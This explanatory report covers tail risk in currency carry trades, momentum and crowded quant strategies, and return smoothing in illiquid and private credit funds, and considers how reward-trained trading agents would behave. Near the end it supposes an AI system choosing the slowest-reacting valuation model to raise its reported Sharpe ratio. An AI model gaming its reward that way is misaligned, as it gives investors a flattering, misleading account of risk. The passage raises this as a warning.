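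A portfolio that lent in the three currencies with the highest interest rates and borrowed in the three with the lowest had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.78 on quarterly returns, with a skewness of −0.98. American shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.41 and a skewness of −0.88. Rewarding an AI for its Sharpe ratio would have strongly favoured carry over shares, although the two had similar skew. Diversifying didn't remove carry's skew, which was milder, at −0.70, in a portfolio with only one currency on each side.

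*Crash Risk in Currency Returns* (2018) supports the link with a different method. In its model of exchange rates, the probability of a sudden fall in the dollar rises with the US interest rate.

### From losses to forced selling

Currencies sometimes crash without news to explain it. For example, the dollar fell sharply against the yen on 7 and 8 October 1998, a week before the Federal Reserve's surprise rate cut. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that such crashes happen when carry traders run short of funding and have to close their positions.

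Suppose a trader has $10 of capital, owes yen worth $100, and may borrow up to ten times the capital. If the yen rises 3%, the debt grows to $103 and the capital shrinks to $7. The trader may now owe only $70, and so has to buy $33 of yen to repay the rest. If the broker reacts to the volatility by cutting the limit to seven times capital, the trader has to buy another $21. These purchases push the yen up further, so other carry traders lose money and have to buy too. Gains don't set off a similar loop, because brokers don't force traders with a profit to borrow more. Carry returns can therefore have negative skew even if good and bad news are equally common and equally large.

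In weeks when the VIX rose, speculators cut their carry positions and carry trades lost money on average. But changes in the VIX explained only about 5% of the weekly variation in the carry portfolio's returns, so this is weak evidence for the loop.

Banerjee, Boneva and colleagues (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, provide better evidence in *Monetary policy transmission to exchange rates*. They compared how the Swiss franc and the yen reacted to surprises in their own central banks' interest-rate decisions. When speculators already had large bets against the currency, a surprise of 0.25 percentage points moved the franc by 4% and the yen by almost 10%. When those bets were small, neither currency moved significantly.

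The effect came from surprise rate increases, which hurt carry traders, and speculators then closed many of their bets against the franc. The evidence that they also closed bets against the yen is barely significant, partly because Japan has rarely raised rates. Still, the size of a currency crash seems to depend heavily on how many traders hold the same position, which an agent can't infer from interest rates and past prices alone.

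### How much of the return pays for crashes?

Several groups have used currency options to measure how much of the carry return is payment for crash risk, and their answers differ. Some of them checked, as in the previous section, how much profit remains once the investor buys crash insurance.

In *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?*, Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2011) argue that the returns do reflect a peso problem, based on a study of carry trades in which the investor buys options to limit losses. The rare event in their account is a loss at a time when investors value an extra dollar unusually highly, as they might in a severe recession, rather than a very large loss. A reward based on trading profit would not capture this risk even if the event occurred in training, because it counts a dollar lost in a recession the same as a dollar lost in a boom.

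Jurek (2013), in *Crash-Neutral Currency Carry Trades*, concludes that peso problems do not explain carry returns. He studied the ten G10 currencies, all from developed economies, and insured each of the 45 pairs with its own options, which paid out only after a large fall. The insured trades still earned clearly positive returns. The payment for crash risk was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of the total return. A cautious allowance for the cost of trading options raised that estimate to between 1.3 and 1.6 points.

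Jurek attributes the conflict between his results and those of Burnside and colleagues to two of their choices. They used options with strikes at the current exchange rate, which also insure against small losses, and they hedged each currency separately against the dollar, so they paid for protection the trade didn't need against dollar movements.

*Crash Risk in Currency Markets* (Farhi, Fraiberger and colleagues, 2015) uses option prices to estimate a model of rare global disasters. It attributes 1.6 percentage points of a 4.3% annual carry return to disaster risk.

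| Estimate | Period of the option data | Share of the carry return attributed to crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jurek, before option trading costs | 1999–2012 | Less than 10% |
| Jurek, after option trading costs | 1999–2012 | 20–30% |
| Farhi and colleagues, earlier version | 1996–2008 | About 25% |
| Farhi and colleagues, 2015 version | 1996–2014 | 37% |

Each side has a reasonable objection to the other's method. Jurek points out that Farhi and colleagues used only options against the dollar and treated every jump as part of a global shock, which would make their estimate too high. Farhi and colleagues reply that a simple put can't fully insure against a disaster over a realistic horizon, so insured returns give a biased measure of disaster risk.

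The results also depend on the sample period. In an earlier version of Jurek's paper, with data ending in 2008, crash-insured returns were indistinguishable from zero once he removed the portfolio's net exposure to the dollar. On that evidence, crash risk could explain the entire return.

Payment for the risk of sudden crashes therefore probably makes up a minority of the return, but the rest isn't necessarily safe income. Jurek's carry portfolio lost 35% in 2008 through a series of bad months, without a single crash like that of October 1987. Insurance that an investor renews every month, with a strike well below the latest exchange rate, would pay little in such a decline. An investor would surely call a 35% loss a tail event, yet a method based on this insurance counts much of the payment for bearing it as compensation for ordinary risk. Some individual trades lost money even faster. Farhi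 and colleagues note that investors who borrowed yen to lend in New Zealand dollars lost almost 30% in October 2008 alone.

Carry traders may earn another part of their return for moving prices in the right direction. Brunnermeier and colleagues found that exchange rates at first react too little to changes in interest rates, so early carry trading seems to push exchange rates towards the level that uncovered interest parity implies.

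### August 2024 and since

Carry trades unwound quickly in August 2024. The Bank of Japan had raised interest rates, and on 2 August a slightly disappointing US jobs report made investors more worried about a recession. On Monday 5 August, Japan's TOPIX share index fell 12% and the VIX briefly rose above 60. In *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*, Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues (2024) argue that the news was too minor to explain such large moves, and that forced selling by leveraged investors amplified them.

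They estimate that yen carry trades totalled very roughly ¥40 trillion ($250 billion) before the event. Speculators' bets against the yen in futures, the most visible part, peaked at only about ¥2 trillion. Yen lending to offshore centres such as the Cayman Islands exceeded ¥80 trillion, but much of it may have financed other investments. Margin requirements rose during the turmoil, as expected from the loop. Japan's main clearing house required deposits 60–80% larger on bets that share indices would rise.

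Hedge funds had become more exposed to carry beforehand. BIS's *Hedge fund exposure to the carry trade* (2024) found that their returns had moved more closely with carry returns since 2022, even in funds meant to diversify across many strategies. These multi-strategy funds had leverage of about 4 to 1, or 14 to 1 including derivatives. A jump in measured value at risk probably forced them to sell several kinds of asset at once. Value at risk is low in calm markets, so limits based on it let funds build larger positions. When volatility rises, those limits make many funds cut their positions at the same time.

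Yet no major fund failed, and the S&P 500 recovered the week's losses by Friday. Aquilina and colleagues note that exchange rates moved no more than in earlier carry crashes. They add that many share-option strategies, like carry trades, are implicit bets on low volatility. An agent that sold options and held carry trades would look diversified in calm markets but could lose on both at once.

Investors have since rebuilt these positions. Hedgeweek reported in 2026 that hedge funds' net bets against the yen were close to their highest since 2007. By late October the Bank of Japan's interest rate was 1.25% (Mason, 2026, *Yen Carry Trade Risks Before Japan's 30 October Decision*), so borrowing yen had become more expensive. On 20 November the yen was up 0.75% in 24 hours, more than any other G10 currency. ActionForex's *The Yen Capitalised on the Flight from Risk* (2026) attributes this partly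 to investors reducing leverage. The move was about a sixth of the rise that would erase a year's gain in the worked example, but a carry trader with 20 times leverage would have lost about 15% of their capital.

### Would a learning system find the trade?

Interest income is a promising signal for a trading agent because it is known in advance and accrues daily, but exchange rates are much noisier. If a pair pays 4.5% a year and its exchange rate has a volatility of 10%, the interest alone gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.45, and an agent would need about 20 years of returns to distinguish that from luck. It would need fewer years if it had data on many currencies or received the gap between the two interest rates as an input.

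Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading*, trained agents on daily data for 36 currency pairs from December 2010 to October 2021. The last two-thirds of the data served as the test period. The reward was the average return minus a penalty for variance, and each day's return included trading costs and the interest the position earned or paid.

When the researchers left costs and interest out of the reward, their dollar–rouble agent mostly held dollars, which was profitable because the rouble was falling. When they included both, with an interest gap of about 6%, the agent switched to a carry trade, borrowing dollars and holding roubles. It lost money because the interest it earned didn't make up for the rouble's rapid fall. This shows that interest income can lead an RL agent into a losing carry trade, but the example covers only one currency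 pair, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

The results for all 36 pairs look quite different. The table compares the agents with a rule that trades on forecast returns and a rule that always takes the side that earns interest.

| | RL agents | Forecasting rule | Carry rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual return divided by volatility | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.70 |
| Interest earned or paid (sum of daily returns) | −56% | −95% | +91% |
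| Worst day | −14.1% | −20.2% | −34.4% |
| Best day | 24.5% | 42.3% | 20.0% |

The RL agents paid more interest than they earned, so on balance they were not carry traders. Their largest daily gain exceeded their largest daily loss, while the carry rule's largest loss exceeded its largest gain. But carry was a poor strategy in this test because interest rate gaps had been small since 2008 and the agents had to trade at 5 p.m. in New York, when trading costs are highest. An agent trained on data from 1986 to 2006 would have had much more reason to choose carry.

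In Brunnermeier and colleagues' regressions on those earlier data, the link between interest rates and negative skew was about six standard errors from zero, while the link between interest rates and returns was less than three. The evidence that carry trades crash was therefore stronger than the evidence that they make money. Most rewards would leave out this warning, because a reward based only on average return and variance makes no direct use of skew.

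Using past returns as an input could increase an agent's exposure to crashes. After a currency had performed well, its skewness was more negative and insurance against a fall was cheaper, so an agent that followed recent profits would hold the most carry when the crash risk was highest. Rewarding the agent for its Sharpe ratio would also discourage it from buying the insurance. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite earlier work on carry trades from 1999 to 2007 in which trades with more protection had lower Sharpe ratios.

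## Why do momentum and other crowded factor strategies crash?

Carry traders rank currencies by interest rate, lend in those at the top and borrow in those at the bottom. A factor strategy similarly ranks assets by a measurable characteristic, or factor. For shares, common factors include cheapness, profitability and recent returns. The investor buys shares at one end of the ranking and shorts those at the other, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later. If the two sides are equal in value, the portfolio usually has little exposure to the market as a whole, so it can look safe.

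Momentum is a factor strategy that buys recent winners and shorts recent losers. It resembles trend following, which had positive skew in Lempérière and colleagues' data. But a trend follower can short everything when all prices are falling, while a momentum investor always owns some shares and shorts others. The short positions cause momentum's worst losses.

### Losers that leap in a rebound

In *Momentum Crashes*, Daniel and Moskowitz (2014) tested a momentum strategy on American shares from 1927 to March 2013. Each month, the strategy ranked shares by their returns over the previous year, leaving out the latest month, then bought the top tenth and shorted the bottom tenth. It earned 17.9% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for the market. The skewness of its monthly returns was −4.70, far worse than the market's −0.57.

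The momentum strategy's two worst months were July and August 1932, when it lost 61% and 74%, or 90% in total. Over those two months the market rose 82% and the winners gained 32%, but the losers gained 232%. In March and April 2009 the strategy lost 42% and 46%, or 69% in total.

Momentum crashes when the market recovers. The market rose in all fifteen of the strategy's worst months, and it had fallen over the two years before fourteen of them. After a long fall, the biggest losers are mostly risky companies whose shares move more than the market, and many are deep in debt. At the start of March 2009 the losers, which included Citigroup, Ford and General Motors, were on average 84% below their peaks.

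A share in such a company behaves like a call option. Suppose a company has assets of $105 million and debts of $100 million, so its shares are worth roughly $5 million. If the assets gain 10%, the shares are worth $15.5 million. If the assets lose 10%, the shares are worthless, but the shareholders don't owe the shortfall. Someone who has shorted all the shares would therefore gain $5 million from the 10% fall but lose $10.5 million from the 10% rise.

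Daniel and Moskowitz estimate that after a two-year market decline, a further 10% fall in the market adds about 7% to the momentum portfolio's return, while a 10% rise subtracts about 15%. This is roughly the payoff from selling call options on the market. Debt can't fully explain the pattern, because they also found it in currencies, commodities and government bonds.

An agent trained on data from 1940 to 2000 would have encountered only one of momentum's fifteen worst months, a 24% loss in January 1974.

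### Cutting positions when volatility rises

Momentum crashes are partly predictable, because they follow market declines and come when volatility is high. Daniel and Moskowitz worked out how large the position should be each month to give the highest Sharpe ratio over the whole period:

w = μ/(2λσ²),

where μ is the strategy's forecast return for the month, σ² is its forecast variance and λ is a constant that sets the overall level of risk. If forecast volatility doubles and the forecast return stays the same, the investor should cut the position to a quarter. In practice the forecast return also falls in volatile markets after a decline, and can turn negative.

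This rule roughly doubled the Sharpe ratio of the plain strategy. Daniel and Moskowitz fitted the forecasts in their main comparison to the full sample, crashes included, so a trader in 1932 could not have used them. But a simpler rule, which only keeps volatility steady, also beat the plain strategy, and both rules helped even in periods without a great crash. An agent rewarded for its Sharpe ratio could therefore learn to cut its momentum positions in volatile markets even if its training data contained no crash, and in this case the reward would reduce tail risk.

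Hedging was less successful. After a market decline, momentum tends to lose when the market rises, so an investor might buy the market index to offset these losses. When Daniel and Moskowitz set the size of the hedge from past returns, the hedged portfolio did worse than the unhedged one in the years around the 1932 crash. An earlier study found that hedging worked very well, but it calculated the hedge partly from future returns.

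Like the value-at-risk limits discussed with carry trades, volatility scaling can make many funds cut the same positions at once, a drawback that a test on past prices cannot show.

### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several quant funds, which trade on statistical models, suffered unprecedented losses that began while the stock market was fairly calm. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' positions, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple, similar strategy. Each day it bought the previous day's losers and shorted the winners. Momentum strategies do the opposite, over much longer periods.

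Before trading costs, the strategy's average return had fallen from 0.57% a day in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006 as more money went into the same trades. To earn as much in 2006 as it would have with 2 to 1 leverage in 1998, a fund would have needed leverage of nearly 8 to 1.

| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Strategy at 2 to 1 | Strategy at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | 0.6% | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | 1.4% | −2.8% | −11.3% |
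| Thursday 9 | −3.0% | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 23.7% |

With 8-to-1 leverage, the strategy lost a quarter of its capital in three days. A fund that kept all its positions would have finished the week down 5.5%, while one that halved them on Thursday evening would have finished down about 15%. Among real funds, Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% that week.

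Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund or trading desk, probably short of cash because of losses on mortgage-related debt, closed its share positions quickly. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their positions to limit losses, which moved prices further. Friday's rebound supports this account, because prices would probably not have recovered so fast if the strategies had stopped working.

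The evidence was indirect, but Khandani and Lo (2011) re-examined the question using transactions data. They inferred from simulations that there was a 45-minute burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. They also concluded that market makers temporarily withdrew capital from 8 August.

The same simulated strategy had shown almost no strain in August 1998, when Russia's default caused huge losses at bond-trading funds. A long enough record eventually reveals the risk in a peso problem, but this risk grew with the amount of borrowed money in the trade, so adding older data, including that crisis, would only have made the strategy look safer.

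### Funds that share one rare shock

Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, said of that week that the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Lo's common-shock model, mentioned earlier in connection with option sellers, shows how a risk calculation can produce such a number. The return of fund i is

Rᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢΛ + IZ + εᵢ.

Here αᵢ is a constant, Λ is the market's return, βᵢ is the fund's exposure to it, and εᵢ is the fund's own random variation. Z is a shock that hits every fund equally, and I is 1 if the shock occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The shock occurs with probability p.

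For funds with no market exposure, βᵢ is zero. The only thing two funds then have in common is the shock, so the covariance of their returns is pσ_Z², where σ_Z² is the variance of the shock. Each fund's total variance is pσ_Z² + σ_ε², where σ_ε² is the variance of its own variation. Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation. With p = 0.001 and a shock variance ten times the fund's own, it is

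0.001 × 10/(0.001 × 10 + 1) = 0.0099.

When the shock occurs, p drops out and the correlation is 10/(10 + 1), or about 0.91.

Suppose an investor spreads money equally over 100 such funds, and each fund's own variation has a standard deviation of 1%. The portfolio's standard deviation is about 0.14% over the long run but 3.2% during a shock, so an ordinary shock looks like a 22-standard-deviation event. If each period is a month, a three-year record has a 96% chance of containing no shock.

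In the model, the probability of the shock is fixed, and a shared gain is as likely as a shared loss. In August 2007, the funds' crowding and leverage probably made a shared loss more likely and larger.

### Drawdowns in 2025 and 2026

Quant funds have had several smaller setbacks recently. They lost an estimated 4.2% in a steady run of bad days from June to late July 2025, according to MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble*. Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025) reports that Goldman Sachs traced losses to funds leaving crowded short positions. MSCI found unusual correlations between several factors, including momentum and profitability, and considers the unwinding of crowded positions a plausible cause.

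In October 2025, popular momentum trades in technology shares, gold and cryptocurrencies reversed. Hedgeweek's *Market reversals hit quant hedge funds* reports that quant hedge funds lost an average of 1.7% during part of the month, but one $20 billion Renaissance Technologies fund reportedly lost about 15% by 10 October. Crowded trades in American shares caused another drawdown in January 2026. Goldman estimated it at about 1%, and UBS estimated 2.8% for funds focused on the United States, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds see worst drawdown since October as crowded trades unwind* (2026).

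A larger loss followed between 22 June and 8 July 2026, when quant funds' average return for the year fell from 14.4% to 10.8%, as Mackenzie and Cooper report in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*. Most of the losses came from short positions. Goldman blamed a collapse in momentum trades and sharp swings between groups of shares, according to Bao Yilong's 2026 article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Goldman also said that leveraged funds tied to Samsung and SK Hynix had created a feedback loop in South Korea's share index. Such funds must buy after a rise and sell after a fall, like the volatility products that collapsed in 2018.

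In mid-October 2026 investors sold AI-related shares heavily, and funds run by human stock pickers lost 2.9% in a week. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) also cites more worrying data from Goldman. Stock-picking, quant and multi-strategy funds had already all fallen by more than 0.8% on the same day three times in 2026, which had not happened once between the Covid crash and the end of 2025.

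These average losses show that funds with different methods can end up in the same trades. The losses are small compared with those of August 2007, and since many quant funds follow fixed rules, they aren't evidence of how learning systems behave.

### Can crowding measures predict the losses?

Analysts measure crowding by how much funds' holdings overlap, how heavily investors have shorted a share, or how closely funds' returns move together. Before the losses of July 2026, Goldman's measure of crowding in hedge fund portfolios had reached a record high, according to iTiger's *Goldman Sachs Flags Historic Underperformance for Hedge Funds in July*. That was a useful warning, but one success is little evidence of how often such a measure gives false alarms.

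The main difficulty is predicting when a crash will come. Khandani and Lo's data show the leverage needed to match 1998 returns, which is a rough sign of crowding. It had already reached 5.5 to 1 in 2003, four years before the crash, and fell to 3 to 1 in 2004. A fund that left in 2003 would have missed years of profit. Market conditions may be a better guide for momentum, since past market declines and high volatility predicted poor momentum returns in Daniel and Moskowitz's data.

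### Would learning systems crowd together?

Khandani and Lo argue that quant funds tend to make the same bets because their methods draw on the same historical data, and many also use the same commercial risk models. RL agents trained on the same prices with the same reward could also end up making the same bets.

Agents built on language models may also share the same model. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a study in which two leading models' sentiment ratings had a correlation of 0.78. In the same study, language models extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasters did. Agents that extrapolate will favour recent winners, which could push many of them into momentum trades.

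Kohli simulated a market in which AI agents manage many clients' money. The agents trade 20 large American stocks, with returns drawn from 1990–2022 data, and their trades move prices. They follow programmed rules rather than using language models, but Kohli set the correlation between their views using measurements of real language models. Half of the agents cut their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve their holdings after a 15% loss.

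One provider accounts for about 80% of chatbot use. At that concentration, the agents' views were about as diverse as those of two independent investors, however many clients the agents served. Having many equally popular providers would raise that number to only 3.5, because the views of different models partly overlap.

Yet concentration did not make market-wide selling worse. Kohli's tail measure is the smallest index fall that agents' trading caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods. It was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones did not measurably change it. Agents with similar views mostly swap one share for another, whereas automatic risk rules make them sell everything at once. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents with 10% of the market deepened a 40% fall by almost 9 percentage points. Spreading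 trades over five days, varying the risk rules between clients and capping trading under stress cut the tail measure by 63%.

Kohli concludes that model concentration instead drives crowding in individual shares, but the simulation supports this only weakly. Switching to ten equal providers reduced these price distortions by 1% in the main version, which is within the margin of error, and by 5% when agents held stronger views. Concentration mattered much more when one provider's model made a serious error. The index fell 1.05% if the error was in the dominant model and 0.19% if it was in one of ten equal models.

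In simulated markets that Kohli held back for testing, a measure based on the agents' total trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in tail losses, while provider concentration explained none. But the measure uses the same formula for price effects as the simulator, so it would probably do less well in a real market.

Learners could plausibly spread out instead. Crowded trades earn less, as the decline in Khandani and Lo's strategy shows, so an agent that keeps learning has a reason to look for trades that others have missed. Developers can also use different data, trading horizons and rewards. In Kohli's simulation, tailoring views more closely to each client reduced distortions in individual shares by 10–15%, though it slightly increased market-wide selling. Some agents might also profit by buying what others are forced to sell, but Kohli's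 model leaves out such traders.

Crowding can raise returns before it lowers them, because each new buyer pushes up the price for those already in the trade. In the second quarter of 2026, popular AI shares brought hedge funds large gains while crowding rose to a record high. An agent retrained on those months would have had good reason to buy them too. When returns fell before 2007, managers typically borrowed more to make up the difference. An agent rewarded for profit has the same incentive if it is allowed to borrow.

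## How do illiquid assets make measured risk look low?

Carry and momentum traders mostly use assets with daily market prices, so a loss enters the record as soon as it happens. Office buildings, company loans and stakes in private companies may not trade for years, so a fund that owns them has to estimate their value with an appraisal or a model. These estimates tend to lag behind the market, which spreads a sudden loss over several reports. This effect, called return smoothing, can make a fund look safe even if its record includes a crash.

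### Why estimated values lag

Appraisers often rely on recent sales of similar buildings, which took place at older prices. But even a fund that reports its best estimate can produce smooth returns, as Couts, Gonçalves and Rossi (2024), in *Unsmoothing Returns of Illiquid Funds*, show with a simple model. The fund learns what its assets were worth last quarter, but has only a noisy signal of how their value has changed since. Its best estimate therefore moves by only a fraction of the signal,

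π = σ²/(σ² + ν²),

where σ² is the variance of true changes in value and ν² is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, π is one half. When property prices fall 10%, the fund will on average report a 5% loss this quarter and the other 5% next quarter.

A single estimate of this kind wouldn't look smooth, because its random error adds as much variance as the caution removes. But when a fund values many buildings separately, these errors largely cancel out, while the caution still smooths the fund's total value.

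### How smoothing changes the Sharpe ratio

The standard model comes from Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge-Fund Returns*. The reported return is a weighted average of the true returns in the current period and the H periods before it:

reported return = θ₀Rₜ + θ₁Rₜ₋₁ + … + θ_H Rₜ₋H.

The weights θ add up to 1, so every gain or loss eventually appears in full and the average return is unchanged. If true returns are uncorrelated over time and have variance σ², the reported variance is

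σ²(θ₀² + θ₁² + … + θ_H²).

When the weights are positive and there are at least two of them, the sum of their squares is less than 1. Reported volatility is the true volatility multiplied by the square root of this sum, and the reported Sharpe ratio is the true ratio divided by the same square root.

Suppose a fund spreads each month's true return over three monthly reports, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A 20% loss in one month then appears as losses of 10%, 6% and 4% in three successive months. If true returns are independent over time, the ratio of reported to true volatility is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = √0.38, or about 0.62.

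| Measure | Reported figure as a share of the true one |
|---|---|
| Average return | 100% |
| Volatility | 62% |
| Sharpe ratio | 162% |
| Beta to the market in the same month | 50% |
| Skewness | 68% |
| Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) | 50% |

Smoothing therefore also weakens the signs of tail risk. A deflated Sharpe ratio calculated from smoothed returns would start from a Sharpe ratio that is too high and include too small a penalty for skew and fat tails.

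The distortion is smaller when returns are measured over longer periods. With these weights, the measured volatility of twelve-month returns is about 97% of its true value, because most of each year's gains and losses appear within that year. An analyst with a long record can therefore get a better estimate from annual returns than from monthly ones.

### Recovering the true returns

Smoothing leaves a trace called autocorrelation, a correlation between one period's return and the next. In the example, the correlation between successive months is 0.55, although the true returns have none. An analyst can estimate the weights from this pattern and then work backwards:

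Rₜ = (reported return − θ₁Rₜ₋₁ − θ₂Rₜ₋₂)/θ₀.

Applied to the reported losses of 10%, 6% and 4%, the formula gives a 20% loss followed by two months of zero.

Couts and colleagues applied this method to 5,069 hedge funds with data from 1995 to 2017. Some of their results by fund style are below. Relative-value funds bet on price gaps between related securities, event-driven funds bet on events such as mergers, and CTAs mostly follow trends using futures.

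| Fund style | Average autocorrelation of single funds | Autocorrelation of the style's average return | The same after unsmoothing each fund | Reported Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative value | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Event driven | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Emerging markets | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Long-short | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Global macro | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.23 |
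| CTA | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.15 |

The two styles with the smoothest returns also had the highest Sharpe ratios. CTAs showed no smoothing, as expected for funds that trade futures with daily prices.

The fourth column shows a flaw in the older method, which removed nearly all the autocorrelation from individual funds but left a lot in their average. Funds can smooth market-wide changes more than changes specific to their own assets, but the older method gives both the same weights. Couts and colleagues therefore unsmooth the average return of similar funds first, then each fund's difference from that average, and add the two results.

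For the least liquid hedge funds, the method reduced the typical Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.32 and the average alpha from 3.1% to 1.9% a year. It barely changed the results for the most liquid funds, which suggests that it doesn't create the appearance of risk where there is none.

The effect was larger for 66 private funds that own commercial property in the United States. The usual model for property treats each quarter's reported return as a mix of the latest true return and earlier *reported* returns. If the model uses only the previous quarter's reported return, with weight a, reported volatility is √((1 − a)/(1 + a)) of true volatility. At the funds' average autocorrelation of 0.45, that would be 62%. Couts and colleagues used two past quarters and found an even bigger gap between reported and true volatility.

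| Private property funds, 1994–2017 | As reported | Older method | Three-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual volatility | 13.1% | 25.3% | 24.1% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Beta to listed property companies | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Annual alpha | 4.3% | 2.7% | 1.6% |

In the reported figures, these funds seemed to have almost no connection to listed property and to earn most of their return through skill. The correction removed more than 60% of their alpha, the return attributed to skill.

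Unsmoothing can only rearrange losses that the fund has reported. If a lender had no wave of defaults during the sample period, it will raise the lender's measured volatility but will not show how much such a wave would cost.

### Honest delay and deliberate misvaluation

A manager can also smooth returns on purpose, for example by delaying a write-down until after raising money for a new fund. Getmansky and colleagues concluded that illiquidity was the most likely explanation for the autocorrelation in hedge fund returns, and Couts and colleagues cite two later studies that agree. Couts and colleagues do not try to separate illiquidity from deliberate smoothing, because an investor estimating true risk needs the same correction either way. According to Inquire Europe, Gonçalves noted in a tutorial that smooth returns appear in venture capital and buyouts but not in public shares, which also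 fits the illiquidity explanation.

This evidence concerns the average fund, so it doesn't show that any particular manager is honest. It helps to check whether a fund reports gains and losses with the same delay. If the delay is honest, stated values should be too low after prices rise and too high after they fall, whereas a manager hiding losses would report gains promptly and delay only the losses. The standard model uses the same weights for gains and losses, so it would not detect this difference. An investor could instead compare the prices at which the fund sells assets with their last stated values.

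An AI system could blur the distinction between deliberate and unintentional smoothing of returns. If a developer let it choose among several defensible valuation models and rewarded it for the reported Sharpe ratio, it would tend to choose the model that was slowest to reflect changes in market value. This would affect investors in much the same way as deliberate smoothing, even though nobody had decided to mislead them.

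### Private credit in 2025 and 2026

Private credit funds lend directly to companies, and their loans rarely trade. *Private credit is making big promises but can it keep them?* (Kilgour, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve report that put the American market at about $1.9 trillion in 2025, up from $240 billion in 2012. Many newer funds are semi-liquid, meaning investors can ask for their money back every quarter at the fund's stated value, although borrowers take years to repay the loans. Each fund usually limits withdrawals to 5% of its shares per quarter.

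Withdrawal requests have risen sharply. At business development companies, American funds that lend to mid-sized firms, average redemptions rose from 1.6% of stated value in the third quarter of 2025 to 4.5% in the fourth, according to ABF Journal's *Private Credit's Liquidity Test*. *A Five Percent Cap Is Not an Exit* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, investors asked to withdraw roughly 10% of Blackstone's private credit fund and 16% of Cliffwater's. Both funds paid out only 5%. If Cliffwater kept meeting about 31% of each quarter's requests, an investor trying to withdraw everything would still have 22% of their original holding after a year.

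When a fund's stated value lags behind a falling market, investors have a reason to leave early. Suppose a fund has 100 shares with a stated value of $100 each, but its loans are really worth only $90 per share. If holders of five shares leave at the stated value, the fund pays out $500 and the remaining shares are worth $89.47 each. If holders of half the shares left, the rest would be worth $80 each. Those who stay bear this loss whether the overvaluation is honest or deliberate.

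In *The Fragility of Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds*, Fang, Goldstein and Zeng (2026) conclude that inflated values played an important part in amplifying recent withdrawals. They also find that cash reserves and loan repayments cannot fund repeated redemptions of 5% a quarter. The funds then have to sell loans, borrow or delay payments, which imposes further costs on the remaining investors. Redemption caps therefore do not remove the incentive to withdraw first.

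Offers from outside buyers are another check on the values that funds report. In July 2026, Cox Capital Partners made tender offers for fund shares. Murugaboopathy (2026), reporting on the offers in *Private credit roundup*, noted that investors who want to leave immediately may have to sell for less than the reported value. Such a discount is weak evidence that the reported value is wrong, because buyers also want compensation for taking on an asset that is hard to sell. But it shows that investors who need cash can't count on getting the reported value.

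### The case for holding illiquid assets

Defenders of these funds argue that the caps work as intended. Dechert's *Don't Believe the Headlines*, a law firm's defence of business development companies, argues that meeting every withdrawal request would force funds to sell loans for potentially much less than they would eventually recover. Alternative Credit Investor's *Semi-liquid structures* (2026) reports a similar view, that the caps protect investors in times of stress. The example above supports part of this, since the cap limited the remaining investors' loss to 53 cents a share instead of $10.

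A more general defence is that investors with long horizons needn't care about monthly prices. In *A Dynamic Model of Private Asset Allocation*, Chen, Gambarotta and colleagues (2025) tested this by using machine learning to work out how an investor who cares only about wealth after ten years should divide money between shares, bonds and private equity. It made little difference whether the investor used reported private equity returns or unsmoothed them first, because smoothing has little effect on returns over long periods.

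This result is a good argument against treating every smooth return as deceptive, but it may not carry over to assets with heavier smoothing. Reported returns in the model had a quarterly autocorrelation of only 0.2, less than half that of the property funds.

Long-term investors can also run short of cash. Private equity investors promise money in advance and must pay when the fund calls for it. In the model, an investor who can't pay has to sell the stake at a discount. This happened to 0.1% of investors who followed the best policy but to 13.6% of those who ignored the business cycle. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, the correlation between private equity and shares was 0.46 in expansions and 0.95 in recessions. An investor who relies on selling shares to meet these calls may therefore have to sell them when both shares and private equity have fallen.

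### What an allocator learns from reported returns

Smoothing matters much more to an allocator, human or machine, that chooses assets by their reported Sharpe ratios. Suppose a listed fund and a private fund have the same true average return and volatility, with a true correlation of 0.6. Splitting the money equally gives the highest true Sharpe ratio. If the private fund's reported return is a weighted average of its true returns in the current and two previous periods, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its measured variance falls to 38% of the true figure and its measured covariance with the listed fund halves. The portfolio with the highest measured Sharpe ratio then has 90% in the private fund. Its measured Sharpe ratio is 58% higher than its true ratio, which is about 7% lower than that of the equal split.

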